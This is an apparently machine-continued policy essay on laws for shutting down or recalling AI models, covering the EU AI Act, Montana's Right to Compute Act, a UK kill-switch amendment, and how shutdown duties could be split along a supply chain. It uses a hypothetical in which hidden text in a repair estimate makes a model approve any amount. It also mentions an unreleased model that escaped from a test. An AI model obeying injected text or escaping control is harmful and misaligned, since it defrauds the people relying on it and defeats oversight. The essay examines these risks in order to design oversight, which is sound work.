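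Neither Article 20 nor Article 26 requires anyone to tell the developer about a fault in the model. If several insurers noticed the same fault, the integrator and the regulators would hear about it, but the developer might go on supplying the model to thousands of other products.

The Act leaves much of the relationship between developer and integrator to their contract. The European Commission's *Article 25* requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. It does not mention a duty on the supplier to stop the model. An integrator could use the agreement to ask for warning before a cut-off, a separate error code for suspensions, or a way to block one insurer at a time.

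This requirement is awkward for open-weight models. Article 25 exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. The developer of an open-weight model therefore seems to need a written agreement with every integrator that builds a high-risk system on it, even though the developer may never learn who they are. A licence that people accept when they download the weights might count as that agreement, but it would do little to help an integrator in an emergency.

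An insurer could also take on the integrator's duties unintentionally. If the integrator sold the tool only for car claims and an insurer adapted it to price health insurance, that insurer would become the provider of a high-risk system. The insurer would then be responsible for disabling the system, even though the wrapper might run on the integrator's computers. The integrator would have to supply documents, explain known failures and give access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that the tool must not be turned into a high-risk system.

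None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and is the first formal set of amendments to the Act, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives the starting date as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as pricing health insurance, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

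### What recalling a model can achieve

The Act does not require a model's developer to fit a stop button, but under *Article 93* the European Commission may ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission can discuss the problem with the developer first. If the developer of one of the most capable models offers to reduce the danger, the Commission can make that offer binding.

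Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that does not comply with these requests up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that come before its rules, describes the requests as a way to enforce developers' obligations, according to the copy on Springlex.

The Commission has been able to ask a developer to recall a model since 2 August 2026, the general starting date in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. For the first 16 months, no integrator has to provide a stop button for a high-risk system built on that model.

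It is unclear what recalling a model would involve. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act defines recall only for an AI system, and the definition covers "any measure aiming to achieve" the system's return or disabling. Returning a car takes it off the road, but a customer could return a copy of a model's weights and keep another.

A complete recall would have to reach every copy. The developer could stop copies on its own servers and any with a lease, but it would need cloud companies' help to stop the copies they host, and it could only ask everyone else to delete theirs.

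If the Commission applied the same definition to models, a developer might carry out a recall just by asking everyone to delete their copies, even if nobody did. That would protect the developer from an impossible demand but leave the copies running. The Commission's request would also bind only the developer, so a host or an insurer with its own copy could keep using it unless another rule prohibited that.

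The Commission's power to restrict a model may be more useful than its power to recall one, if it acts early enough. It could ask a developer to offer a worrying new model only through the developer's own servers until evaluators have examined it. Once people have downloaded the weights, the same request would affect only future supply.

### The shutdown duty that Montana removed

In January 2025, the Montana legislator Daniel Zolnikov introduced *SB 212*, which would have given the duty to deployers. As introduced, the bill applied to anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure. The deployer had to be able to disable the AI's control and return the facility to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". The deployer also had to test a plan for running the facility without AI and review it every year.

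A power company could have complied under any hosting arrangement, because it can disconnect a model from a generator's controls without access to the weights. The model could still answer other customers' questions.

Montana legislators removed the shutdown duty before they passed the bill, as MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* explains. The final law, the *Right to Compute Act* (2025), requires only that the deployer develop a reasonable risk management policy after deploying the system. The bill's title can mislead people about this. Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) records that the governor signed the bill on 16 April but still describes it as "requiring shutdowns".

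Even the policy requirement has a large exception for technology that answers questions or makes recommendations in natural language and is subject to a policy against unlawful content. A chatbot that advised control-room staff might therefore be exempt, but one that operated the equipment probably would not be.

The Act's main purpose is to limit the state's power over computing. Montana's state and local governments may restrict the lawful use of computers and software only when they have a compelling reason and no less restrictive measure would work. In the amended *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), legislators deleted the ability to shut down AI-controlled infrastructure from the list of example compelling reasons. The list is open-ended, so a state agency could still argue for a shutdown order, but the final law offers less support for that argument.

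### British proposals to shut down data centres

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would make operators of certain data centres meet security standards and report serious incidents, according to Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres*. *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), an amendment proposed by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, would allow regulations that let a minister order a data centre, or an AI system running there, to shut down in an emergency.

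The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that AI had contributed to a breach or failure of important computer networks, and that this posed a catastrophic risk. Operators would have to install the equipment needed to obey, keep a secure line open to the minister and hold regular drills. Before reopening after a shutdown, they would have to report what happened and take steps to prevent it from happening again. Failing to meet these requirements would be a crime, and the government could step in by closing premises or turning off systems itself. A company could then ask the High Court to cancel the measures or order compensation.

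The drills may be the most valuable part. An operator that practised shutting down would learn which switches failed and which hospitals or banks had no backup, and could fix these problems before an emergency.

But many data-centre operators only rent out space, electricity and cooling. They can cut the power to a room but can't pick out one model running there, so an order to stop an AI system might also stop unrelated services. A British minister would also struggle to stop a model that served British users from Ireland or the United States. Closing a British data centre might shut down the claims tool's wrapper but leave the model running abroad.

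The amendment covers only AI systems that many people in the UK, or providers of essential services, can use. It might not cover an unreleased model that escaped from a test, like the one involved in the Hugging Face breach.

ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says the campaign group worked with Sobel on the proposal, which more than ten MPs from several parties supported. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds* reports that the proposal had no government endorsement and that the House of Commons had not considered it by 3 June 2026. The Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones later proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

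### Four ways to divide the duty

Suppose a developer discovers that hidden text in a repair estimate can make its model approve any amount. An integrator has built the model into a claims tool that 200 insurers use. For 190 of them, the model runs on the developer's servers. The other ten run the tool and a licensed copy of the model in their own buildings. The integrator also keeps an open-weight model from another developer on its own servers as a fallback.

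A law could divide responsibility for stopping the faulty model in at least four ways.

| Design | 190 insurers using the developer's servers | Ten insurers with their own copies | Integrator's open-weight fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the developer's duty to what it controls | Developer must be able to stop the model | Nobody has to stop it, unless the developer kept control through a lease | Its developer has no duty for downloaded copies |
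| Forbid releases that the developer can't control | Developer must be able to stop the model | Every copy needs a lease, which the developer can end | Its developer could not lawfully have released it |
| Give each party a duty for its own layer | Developer must be able to stop the model, and the integrator the tool | Each insurer must be able to stop its own copy | Integrator must be able to turn it off |
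| Serve one order on everybody | Developer and integrator must obey | Each insurer must obey | Keeps running, unless the order names it |

If the duty covers only what the developer controls, as it did in SB 1047, no developer has to do the impossible. The EU has applied a similar idea to a narrower problem. From 2 December 2026, the AI Act bans AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, if the provider intended this or failed to take reasonable precautions against it. In a recital, the EU suggests that a provider with "effective control", for instance through a web interface, could monitor and report misuse. It also says that corrective measures should be reasonable given how the provider released the system, including as open source.

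The drawback is that the ten licensed copies would keep running. If those insurers account for an average share of the tool's traffic, they would send the faulty model about 216,000 requests a day. Developers would also have an incentive to give up control of copies, as under SB 1047.

A ban on uncontrolled releases would remove that incentive. With 24-hour leases, the developer could stop all ten licensed copies within a day. But the ban would end open-weight releases in the countries that adopted it, and customers could no longer buy a model that worked independently of its developer. The integrator would have no new open-weight models to fall back on, so clerks at the 190 insurers might have to assess claims by hand. Models that people had already downloaded would remain available.

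The argument for such a ban is that nobody can undo a release. The lawyer Andrellos Mitchell, in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful*, warns that people copy, modify and distribute weights "beyond any single actor's reach". Mitchell prefers real-time independent audits to a switch, but the difficulty of recalling weights is also a reason to decide before release whether a model is safe. SB 1047's narrower ban, on releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, seems easier to defend because many small models could do little damage.

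Giving each party a duty for its own layer comes closest to the EU's approach. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) groups the parties into model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers to examine how the Act divides obligations among them. When duties are divided by layer, each party has to stop only what it operates. The ten insurers would be responsible for their own copies, and the integrator could pause payments that the model had already approved.

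The party that discovers a problem may not be able to reach the others. In *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh explain that a company may know its direct suppliers and customers but little about the companies beyond them. They call the point where the company's knowledge ends an "accountability horizon". In the example, the developer knows about the flaw, but only the integrator may know who runs the ten copies. If the developer took one day to warn the integrator, and the integrator took two more to reach the insurers, the copies would handle about 648,000 requests before anyone stopped them. A law that used this design should also require every party to pass warnings both up and down the supply chain.

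A regulator could use one order to make the developer, the integrator and the ten insurers stop using the model at the same time, without waiting for those warnings to travel from company to company. The order could also cover the fallback model if it had the same flaw. The British amendment would make this partly possible, because the regulations could let ministers give orders directly to data centres as well as to suppliers of AI systems.

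To use this power well, a regulator would need an up-to-date list of everyone running a copy. If a popular model had 2,000 licensed customers and the order failed to reach 5% of them, 100 would keep running it. A mistaken order could also do great harm, because even customers using the model safely would have to stop. Mike Litvinenko, a business founder quoted in TechRound, wants a public body with technical expertise to hold the formal authority, subject to a clear standard of evidence and oversight by the courts. Ryoji Morii, another founder quoted there, warns that concentrating authority too much invites abuse, while spreading it too widely makes it useless in an emergency.

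For the claims tool, separate duties seem the best starting point, because they make each party responsible for what it can shut down. A regulator could keep the power to order everyone to stop when a flaw is serious enough to justify the disruption. The case for restricting releases is stronger when a model could help someone attack a power grid than when the likely harm is an overpriced car repair.

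### Whether a supplier should have an off switch

Customers may see a developer's ability to stop its models as a danger, although much of the debate over shutdown laws is based on the assumption that it is good. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act want to require this ability, while the Pentagon gave Anthropic's supposed ability to disable Claude as a reason to exclude the company.

The concern extends beyond the military. Mark Boost, head of the British cloud company Civo, told ITPro that Britain should have emergency powers over AI, but that dependence on foreign technology gives other countries "an effective kill switch" over British infrastructure. ITPro also cites a survey by Proton, another technology company, in which 74% of respondents worried about losing access to services. Civo and Proton would both benefit if customers left large American suppliers, but the withdrawal of Fable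 5 shows that the risk is real.

The best argument for a developer's off switch is that the developer is often the first to learn of a flaw that affects all its customers. It can protect them with one decision, whereas ten insurers with their own copies would each have to read a warning, understand it and act. Some might delay because the model saves them money. Outsiders whom a model can harm, such as a company whose computers it attacks, have no contract with the customer and can't make the customer stop the model. They would be safer if somebody else could intervene.

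The best argument against giving the developer an off switch is that anyone who gains control of it could use it, including a hacker, a foreign government or a new owner of the developer. It could also shut down the model for every customer at once, perhaps during a war or a natural disaster. Customers may have no reliable way to check a developer's promise not to use the switch. A customer that already has a working off switch gains little protection from the developer's, at least if the customer can be trusted to use its own.

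Whether the developer should have a shutdown switch depends on who would suffer from a wrongful shutdown and who would suffer from a failure to shut the model down. If a developer wrongly stopped the claims tool, clerks would have to work by hand, which is a tolerable drawback of being able to respond quickly to fraud. At a hospital that depends on a model during surgery, a wrongful shutdown could kill a patient, so the hospital should control the switch and practise using it. The hardest case is a model that is essential to its customer but could also seriously harm outsiders. Petrie's idea of sharing the keys among several parties would reduce the risk of abuse but slow the response.

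Some of the conflict would disappear if customers could manage without the model. The first version of Montana's bill would have required this of companies that used AI to control critical infrastructure. A power company with a tested backup has less to fear from its supplier shutting down the model, and less reason to hesitate before shutting it down itself. The requirement would be expensive, though, because the company would have to keep enough trained staff to do the AI's work.
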